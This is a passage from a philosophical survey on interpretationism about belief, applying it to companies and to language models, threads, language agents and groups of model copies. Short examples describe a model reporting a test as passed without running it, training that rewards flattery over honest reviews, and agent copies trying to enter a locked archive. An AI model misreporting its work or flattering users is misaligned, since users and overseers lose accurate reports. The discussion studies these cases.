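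Pautz gives the same explanation for why Sally could not have a belief about the exact number of grains of sand in front of her. Suppose an unconscious mechanism makes her scratch her head whenever there are exactly 1,920,762,973 grains. It still seems to her only that there is a lot of sand. Pautz concludes that no behaviour could make it correct to assign her a belief about the number, because her experience gives her no reason to hold one.

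Pautz thinks that the more sophisticated beliefs people have by accepting sentences also require experience, because nobody can understand a sentence without it. He does not discuss collectives, but his view seems to imply that a company without experiences has no simple beliefs. It would have no sophisticated beliefs either, because it would not understand the sentences in its reports and databases. Those sentences are meaningful, but their meaning comes from the people who use the language.

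The taxi firm's sensor would then be like Sally's grain counter. The sensor detects rain and changes what the firm does, but it doesn't appear to the firm that it is raining. But Sally's counter does only one thing. If it also led her to trade sand by the exact grain, refuse unfair exchanges and correct other people's totals, it would be less obvious that she had no belief about the number of grains. Pautz would say that her experience still gave her no reason for such a belief. A defender of corporate belief can reply that a state's function or reliability can also provide a reason, as on Williams's account.

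How much this matters depends partly on what we want to use the word "belief" for. Brouwer and colleagues define agency without mentioning consciousness, so they can agree that a company does not understand rain as Blanca does when she feels it on her face. Pautz's argument is a more serious problem for anyone who claims, as Tollefsen once did, that organisations have beliefs in the ordinary sense, because that sense may well have developed for creatures with experiences.

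Having conscious employees would not help an organisation meet Pautz's requirement, since their experiences belong to them. A few philosophers have considered whether a large group could have experiences of its own. Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious, because it processes information and responds to its surroundings in the ways materialists usually regard as important in animals. Most people find this incredible, and some materialists would add conditions to avoid it. If he is right, Pautz's requirement would exclude the taxi firm but perhaps not the country where it operates.

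## Whether AI systems have beliefs and goals on this account

In one respect, a language model is easier to interpret than Karl or Starbucks, because its developers can read every number in it. The model is a neural network that takes a text, called its context, and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The context includes the conversation so far. The network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine how it does this. A program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the network again. Developers first train the network to predict an enormous amount of human writing, then to give useful replies and carry out tasks such as repairing software.

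### Lewis's problem for a computer

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, restates Lewis's problem for AI systems. The interpreter starts with computational facts about the system, instead of physical facts about Karl, along with relevant facts about its surroundings. The computational facts include the network's structure and weights, its inputs and outputs, its history, and its activations (the temporary values it computes while processing a text). Lewis said that interpreting Karl from complete information was not a real-life task. Chalmers thinks it is closer to being one for AI, because we can know nearly all the computational facts and can find out what the system would do in other circumstances.

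He sets researchers the goal of "thought logging". A second system would take these facts as input and list the first system's attitudes as they changed. For the model that keeps rerunning a failing test, part of the log might read:

- Goal: the test passes.
- Judgement (credence 0.8): the fault is in the date function.
- Goal: I change the date function.
- Action: I change the date function.

No log of a system's attitudes could be complete, since anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only active judgements, or only the most important attitudes. He says nobody has broad and reliable techniques for this yet, and he expects the work to take decades.

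Interpreters need principles even when they have all the data. Two developers who knew every weight could still disagree about whether the credence in the log should be 0.8 or 0.6, much as Blanca's interpreters disagreed about rain. To settle the disagreement, they would need a theory of what makes a state a credence of 0.8.

### Arguments that language models qualify

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask whether language models are like photocopiers and printing presses, which pass on content that people have created. They argue that models could fit this view even though they produce new sentences, because a new sentence can inherit its meaning from the human text behind it. New reference is harder to explain on this view. Suppose a model finds a fault in someone's code that nobody has noticed, and calls it "Mildred" in its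 report. The name seems to refer to the fault, but no person has used it that way. This would be easy to explain if the model had beliefs and intentions about the fault. Interpretationists can say that it does, provided this hypothesis explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald stress that very simple creatures could have attitudes according to interpretationism, and that they make no claims about consciousness or intelligence.

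In *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models' outputs mean nothing because the models lack the right kinds of intentions. So if we use Mildred as evidence that the model has intentions, a critic can reply that "Mildred" only seems to refer to something.

Lewis's interpreter finds out what Karl believes and wants before asking what his sentences mean, which suggests a way to avoid this dispute. But nearly everything a chatbot does is produce text, so if we set aside what the text means, there is little left to interpret. A model that repairs software provides more evidence. Without interpreting a word of its output, we can observe that it changes line 40 after a test of that line fails, and stops when the test passes. A programmer who says that such a model wants to finish the task therefore has better evidence than someone who says the same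 of a chatbot.

Simon Goldstein and Lederman call their position objective interpretationism. In a comment on the Substack newsletter pauldfr, Goldstein compares beliefs to tectonic plates, which exist simply because the best theory of geology needs them to explain its data. Similarly, if the data of psychology are facts about behaviour, a system has beliefs and desires just when the best theory of its behaviour includes them. He sees no more reason to call a model's beliefs "as if" beliefs than to call tectonic plates "as if" objects. He adds that the theory need not posit structured representations inside the model.

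Chalmers, more cautiously, defines a system as having a quasi-belief that p if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes him as saying that interpretationists define belief itself this way, but that he is only stipulating a term, not offering a theory of belief. Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the shape of the flat.

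Congdon objects that quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires are too easy to have. ELIZA, a basic chatbot from the 1960s, would have a quasi-desire to learn about its users. He thinks we must eventually ask whether a model's quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita similarly objects that interpretationism itself ascribes mental states to too many artificial systems.

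ELIZA is a weak example of the problem. It turned users' remarks into questions by following simple rules, and anyone who knows the rules can predict its replies without mentioning a desire. We have no comparably short list of rules for predicting which file a coding model will open next. The problem is more serious for Goldstein's claim that we do not need structured representations, because without some condition on inner structure, Block's look-up-table machine has beliefs too.

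### The network, the conversation or the character

"The model" can mean several things, and an interpreter has to choose among them. Chalmers considers four candidates, as Congdon reports:

| Candidate | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The trained network | Its weights do nothing until a machine runs them |
| A machine that runs the network | It serves many conversations at once, and a conversation can move from one machine to another |
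| A virtual instance, which is one running copy of the network on whatever machines | The company can switch to another network during a conversation, apparently without replacing the interlocutor |
| A thread, which is a series of steps that each receive the conversation so far from the step before | It survives both kinds of change |

Chalmers prefers to identify the things we talk to with threads. In the abstract of his Simons Foundation talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes them as virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. Being virtual does not make them unreal. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* repeats his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which persists and responds reliably to clicks even though many machines around the world implement it.

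Goldstein also holds that each conversation is its own agent, and thinks much of the talk about models' shifting "personas" comes from trying to find a single set of beliefs and desires for the whole model. Interpretationists have good reason to agree. Suppose one network helps a resident argue for a new bypass and, in another conversation, helps her neighbour argue against it. An interpreter who treats the network as one agent has to say it is working against itself. If there are two agents, each is behaving sensibly. The two agents also have different evidence, because only the first has seen the traffic figures the resident pasted in.

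Lewis's later method helps explain what role the network still has. We can treat all the threads of one network as a kind, like his 58C calculators, and interpret the kind before any particular thread. Chalmers distinguishes standing beliefs, which a neural network would store in its weights, from active judgements, which would be in its activations. So every thread might share the belief that Paris is the capital of France, while only one believes that Blanca's test is failing. Choosing a kind is easier here than it was for Karl, because the threads run on exactly the same weights.

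Congdon objects that threads may not be unified. One could in principle switch between two companies' models at every token, and he would expect the resulting text to be coherent. He concludes that if threads exist at all, they exist at the level of single tokens. But an agent that lasted for one token could not rerun a test to check whether a repair had worked. Brouwer and colleagues would trace an agent over time in whichever way makes best sense of what it does. By that test, the longer thread is better, even if two networks take turns producing it. Anyone who thinks inner structure matters will want to know more, since the two networks may share few internal states.

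Congdon also objects that a model's quasi-beliefs seem to change with the character it plays. If a user asks it to play a villain, they seem to reverse at once. If the user tells it to act as a Python interpreter and output only code, the helpful interlocutor disappears. He grants that some preferences persist across conversations, such as the support for animal welfare that Anthropic's Claude models show, but he thinks these are rather sparse. In most cases, he would rather speak of predictions that depend heavily on context.

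Human actors do something similar. If Blanca plays Lady Macbeth, her lines express murderous aims, but her own beliefs about cues and exits explain when she speaks them. We can look for the same division in a thread. Suppose a user asks a model to play a sea captain who insists that the earth is flat, and also to keep an accurate log of the voyage. If the distances in the log are correct for a round earth, the thread believes that the earth is round and merely accepts the captain's view for the game, as a barrister accepts that her client is innocent.

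If the instruction changed everything the model did, including its calculations, the old beliefs would no longer explain any of its behavior. The interpreter would then have to decide whether one agent had changed its mind or a new one had replaced it, as with the coal company that turned against coal overnight.

### Evidence, actions and training

An interpreter of a thread also has to work out what counts as its evidence. The whole context is an obvious candidate, but it includes the model's own earlier output. Suppose a model writes "the test passed" without having run the test, and then moves on to the next job. If every sentence in its context is evidence, it had evidence that the test had passed, so moving on was reasonable. As with the taxi firm, an interpreter who is free to choose the evidence can excuse almost any mistake. The test program's output is a better candidate, because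 it depends on whether the code works.

Identifying the actions is just as hard. Suppose someone asks whether a plan is safe, and the network gives "Yes" a probability of 0.35, "Yeah" 0.25 and "No" 0.40. If each token is a separate action, the most probable action is to say no. If "Yes" and "Yeah" are two ways of doing the same thing, the network is more likely to say yes, by 0.60 to 0.40. To group the tokens, we need to know what they mean. We can identify some larger actions, such as deleting a file, without interpreting the tokens, so these actions are a better starting point.

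Williams would settle these questions for Sally by looking at biological functions. Williams says natural selection explains how a part can be supposed to work in a certain way even when it does not. Training changes a network's weights in whatever direction reduces its errors or increases its reward, so a state can exist because of what it did during training, even though training does not breed a population of networks. Chalmers notes that function-based theories may appeal to the environment in which a system learned as well as the one in which it evolved.

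What such a function is about depends on the kind of training. While a network is learning to predict text, it may develop a state that responds to descriptions of rain. Training preserves this state because it helps to predict the words that follow, whether or not it is raining anywhere, so its function seems to be to respond to a pattern in text. Suppose developers then reward the network when its repairs make a program work. Training will preserve a state that responds to failing tests because the tests really do fail when it occurs. If an error message quoted in a manual later triggers this state, we can say it misrepresents the program as broken. So training on tasks gives a network more of the representational states in Williams's first layer than training on text alone does, though they are mostly about files and programs.

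The states of Sally's chance duplicate have no functions, and Williams adds that its experiences would therefore give it no reason to believe anything. The same should hold for a network whose weights matched a trained model's by chance. But an ordinary copy gets its weights from the original's training, so it presumably inherits the original's functions.

Training can also select for something other than what developers intend. If developers want honest code reviews but people give higher ratings to flattering ones, training will preserve states that produce flattery. The function of those states is to produce honest reviews if the developers' plans determine it, but to win approval if the history of selection does. Anyone applying Williams's account to trained systems has to choose between these views, and his comparison with natural selection favours the one based on selection history.

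### Predicting text and wanting to help

Training a network to predict text does not settle what a thread wants. The forum post *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* says that, in a broad sense, a language model's goal is to model text, just as the goal of humans is reproduction. But natural selection favouring ancestors who reproduced does not mean that Blanca wants children, and she may take precautions against having any. What she wants depends on which desires make sense of what she does, and the same is true of a thread.

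To compare the two interpretations, suppose a programmer has used the wrong date format throughout a file, and 80% of files that begin like this one repeat the mistake further down. A system that wanted to continue the file in the most probable way would repeat the mistake, while a system that wanted to help would correct it. If a model corrects the mistake in 95 of 100 such files, the better interpretation is that it wants to help.

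We can revise the other interpretation to fit by supposing, as Congdon suggests, that the model predicts what a helpful assistant would say. This accounts for the 95 corrections, but to predict what a helpful assistant would do about an unfamiliar fault, the model has to work out what would fix it. The revised interpretation therefore attributes to the model the belief that a certain change would help, and adds a belief about assistants and a desire to imitate them. These additions are worthwhile only if they explain something, as they would if the model gave a wrong answer that assistants typically give, even though its other work showed that it could find the right one. They explain nothing if "a helpful assistant" just means whatever would produce the model's own output, because the desire to imitate an assistant is then again the trivial desire to do exactly what one does.

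Treating accurate prediction as something the model wants also raises a problem. The model writes the text that it then has to continue, so it could make its own task easier. If it gives each of the next ten tokens a probability of 0.5, its chance of predicting all ten is about one in a thousand. If it starts repeating a single word and gives each repetition a probability of 0.99, its chance is about 90%. A system that wanted to predict well and could plan ahead would therefore have a strong reason to write nonsense. Limiting the desire to the next token would avoid this problem, but the desire would then not explain why the model opens a file now that it will need to edit ten steps later.

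"Predicts text" is still a correct description of how developers first trained the network, and it may be the best interpretation of a network that has had no further training. Congdon thinks it may be better to say that AI systems "predict" and "steer" than that they believe and desire. For a thread that opens files, runs tests and asks the user what she meant, "steers towards working code" predicts much the same behaviour as "wants the code to work", so an interpretationist would see little difference between the two descriptions.

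A desire to please the user is harder to distinguish from a desire to help, because useful replies usually please people. An interpreter therefore needs cases in which a useful reply would not please the user. Suppose a user is proud of a function that fails the model's own tests. If the model reports the failure, it seems to want to help, and if it praises the function, it seems to want approval. It may sometimes do one and sometimes the other, depending on how serious the fault is and how proud the user seems. The best interpretation would then assign it both desires, with different weights. Williams's standard of rationality is little help here, because we have no account of what a language model has reason to want.

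### Whether a model's choices reveal preferences

An interpreter who assigns desires to a model needs its choices to have some stable pattern. A welfare assessment that Anthropic published with its Claude 4 models, and that Eleos AI helped to conduct, found that Claude had consistent behavioural preferences (quoted in Daily Nous 2025). In several kinds of experiment, Claude tended to choose creative work, philosophical discussion and chances to be useful, and to avoid tasks that might contribute to real-world harm. The variety of experiments matters because a preference that appeared in only one kind could be a product of the experimental setup.

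The simplest way to test whether a model's choices fit a single utility function is to offer it tasks in pairs. If it picks a poem over a spreadsheet, a spreadsheet over a translation and a translation over a poem, no ranking fits all three choices. Ten tasks make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. A model that chose at random would make circular choices like these in about 30 of the groups, or a quarter. If the tested model does so in only three, its choices are far from random.

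But even choices that fit a utility function perfectly may reveal no preference between the tasks. Suppose the experimenter always names the two tasks in alphabetical order and the model always picks the first. Its choices will never form a cycle, because they will rank all ten tasks alphabetically. If the experimenter asks about every pair in both orders, the model will switch its choice on all 45 pairs.

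Rewording the tasks is a similar check. If the model picks the poem under nine of ten descriptions of the same two tasks, an interpreter can treat the tenth choice as a slip. If it picks the poem under only five, she can't infer a preference about poems from its choices. People's choices also change with the wording of a question, so the model's choices need only be consistent enough for the exceptions to look like mistakes.

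It also matters whether the model only states a choice or also acts on it. People have written a lot about what they enjoy, and a network trained on their writing could produce a list of preferences that had no influence on anything else it did. The tobacco company's public statements were poor evidence of its beliefs for the same reason. A better test would give the model a limited number of steps and let it divide them between the tasks.

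A model that passes every test of this kind and reliably refuses to help with harmful projects may want to prevent harm, or it may want approval and believe that people disapprove of such help. Its choices alone don't show which, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result about planners and rewards applies to it as much as to Blanca. An interpreter could learn more by telling the model that nobody will ever see what it does, but only if the model believes her.

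### Inner states that behave like beliefs

Researchers can also look inside a model. Chalmers says that theories of content mostly rely on two principles. The first is that a state represents what it carries information about, and the second is that it represents whatever fits the way the system uses it. He describes experiments from 2021 to 2024 that test whether states in neural networks meet one or both of these conditions.

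In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues studied how the language model GPT-J completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They disrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations a few at a time. Restoring certain activations in a middle layer was especially effective at bringing back "Paris". They then changed that layer so that the model produced "Rome" instead. The altered model also generated advice to fly to Rome to see the Eiffel Tower.

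This should interest an interpreter because one change affected several kinds of output, whereas a look-up table would need a separate change for each reply. But the altered state did less than a belief normally does, since the model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers also notes that the method treats "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately, which suggests that it identifies something closer to a verbal habit than a belief about cheese.

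Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) obtained better evidence from a network they had trained to play the board game Othello. They used probes, which are simple programs that learn to read some fact from a network's activations. One probe could tell whether there was a black tile on square e4. That alone doesn't show that the network used this information, since activations contain a good deal of information that a network never uses. So the researchers altered the activations to match a white tile on e4, and the network then made moves that suited a white tile better than a black one. The network therefore had a state that carried information about the board, and it used that information to choose moves, which is roughly what Lewis and Williams would expect of a belief.

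These experiments find contents one at a time, and a researcher has to decide in advance which ones to look for. Feng and colleagues (2024) moved towards a more general method. They gave a network a text about several people and used one probe to find names, another to find countries and a third to find which name went with which country. Together, the probes could recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. The third probe worked because the network gives things that belong together similar values in one part of its activations. If this result holds more widely, a compositional interpretation may suit such networks, since they have parts that stand for Greg and Italy and a way of combining them.

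Finding a proposition does not tell us which attitude the system has to it. As Chalmers says, an AI system that believes a war has begun is very different from one that has a war as its goal. In the example of the failing test, researchers might tell a belief from a goal by finding a state with the content that the test passes and strengthening it. If the state is a belief, the model should stop working on the code, because it now believes the test has passed. If it is a goal, the model should keep trying for longer.

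In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that methods that match inner states to beliefs and desires are too fragile, and that interpretation should start from behaviour. The Eiffel Tower experiment supports the claim about fragility. They also seem right that we cannot label a state as a belief without considering what it does. But behaviour alone leaves too many interpretations open, and the Othello experiment was convincing because it combined evidence about behaviour with evidence about inner states. The networks in these experiments were small or early, so the results show what an interpreter could look for in current models but don't establish what she would find.

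### Which interpretational space fits

In a language agent, a program uses a language model to write observations, plans and conclusions in English, stores them, and feeds them back to the model when the agent has to act. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that it is hard to deny that such agents have beliefs and desires as the philosopher Jerry Fodor defined them. Fodor thought that people have an inner language of thought, and a language agent's language of thought is English. The paper also points out that functionalists disagree about which roles matter. If common sense defines the role of a belief, the stored sentences fit it almost by design, but if the role comes from the scientific psychology of humans, an agent that works very differently inside may not qualify.

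Williams suggests that we might treat a person's acceptance of a sentence of a public language as a functional state, like having a sentence of an inner language in one's head. On this proposal, a written sentence that plays the role of a belief is a belief, and the interpreter can assign contents to public and inner words in the same way. This would support the first answer, because the words in a language agent's notes would be suitable things to interpret.

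The notes can play the role of beliefs only if they guide what the agent does. Suppose we change a note from "the fault is in the date function" to "the fault is in the login page". If the agent then opens the file for the login page, the note plays the role of a belief. If it keeps editing the date function, the note is only a comment on its work, and the agent's beliefs must be somewhere else.

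An agent could meet this criterion for some notes and not for others. It could also have a note that a test passed while its activations carry the information that the test failed. If the note determines what the agent reports and the activations determine which files it edits, the best interpretation in terms of English sentences will differ from the best one in terms of activations. There may then be no fact about whether the agent believes that the test passed.

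Pautz would reject all these candidates unless the system had experiences that gave it reasons. Williams does not require experiences, but he does require some inner organisation that a look-up table lacks. The Othello network seems to have a little of this organisation, since its state for a square influences which move it chooses in many different positions.

### Many agents at once

Companies now run many copies of a model at once, and the copies can message one another. If hundreds of copies try to get into a locked archive, the sentence "The agents wanted to get in" could mean several things.

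Saying that a group of threads wanted something could just mean that each thread wanted it. Threads of one network have the same weights, so if their contexts are similar, they should have similar beliefs and desires even without communicating. This would be an aggregate attitude, like teenagers' liking for Facebook. The threads' agreement would also be weak evidence for whatever they agreed on. If 101 people judge a question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If 101 copies of a network each have the same 60% chance but receive the same text and always give the same answer, the majority will be right only 60% of the time.

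The agents may instead have acted jointly, each intending to do its part of a plan and expecting the others to do theirs. Messages that divide up the work, or that lead one agent to wait for another to finish, would support this interpretation. On Ludwig's analysis, joint action requires no agent beyond the threads, although the threads themselves must be able to have intentions.

A collective agent requires more. Suppose hundreds of threads are searching a large program for a fault and recording their results in a shared file. One thread records that the fault occurs only in February, and another that it occurs only in the newest version. A simple script combines the entries and sends new threads to examine the date function in that version. The first two threads have ended and the new ones have received only their instructions, so no thread has had access to both findings, although the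 search as a whole responds to both. An interpreter has reason to ascribe the conclusion to the collective and to say that the shared file grounds it, as the accounts system grounds the electricity company's beliefs.

Under Brouwer and colleagues' test, this system is a collective agent only if its threads' own agency helps explain what it does. It does if the threads decide how to search and argue about which result to trust, but not if a central program makes every decision for them.

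When the threads cannot communicate, the lack of shared information counts against treating them as a single agent, even though they all have the same weights. Suppose one thread learns that a repair has failed while another builds on that repair. A single agent would be acting against its own evidence, whereas two separate agents would each be acting reasonably. This reason for separating them becomes weaker once the threads share a file and read it often. The number of agents could therefore change during a single afternoon, as the threads gained or lost access to the file.
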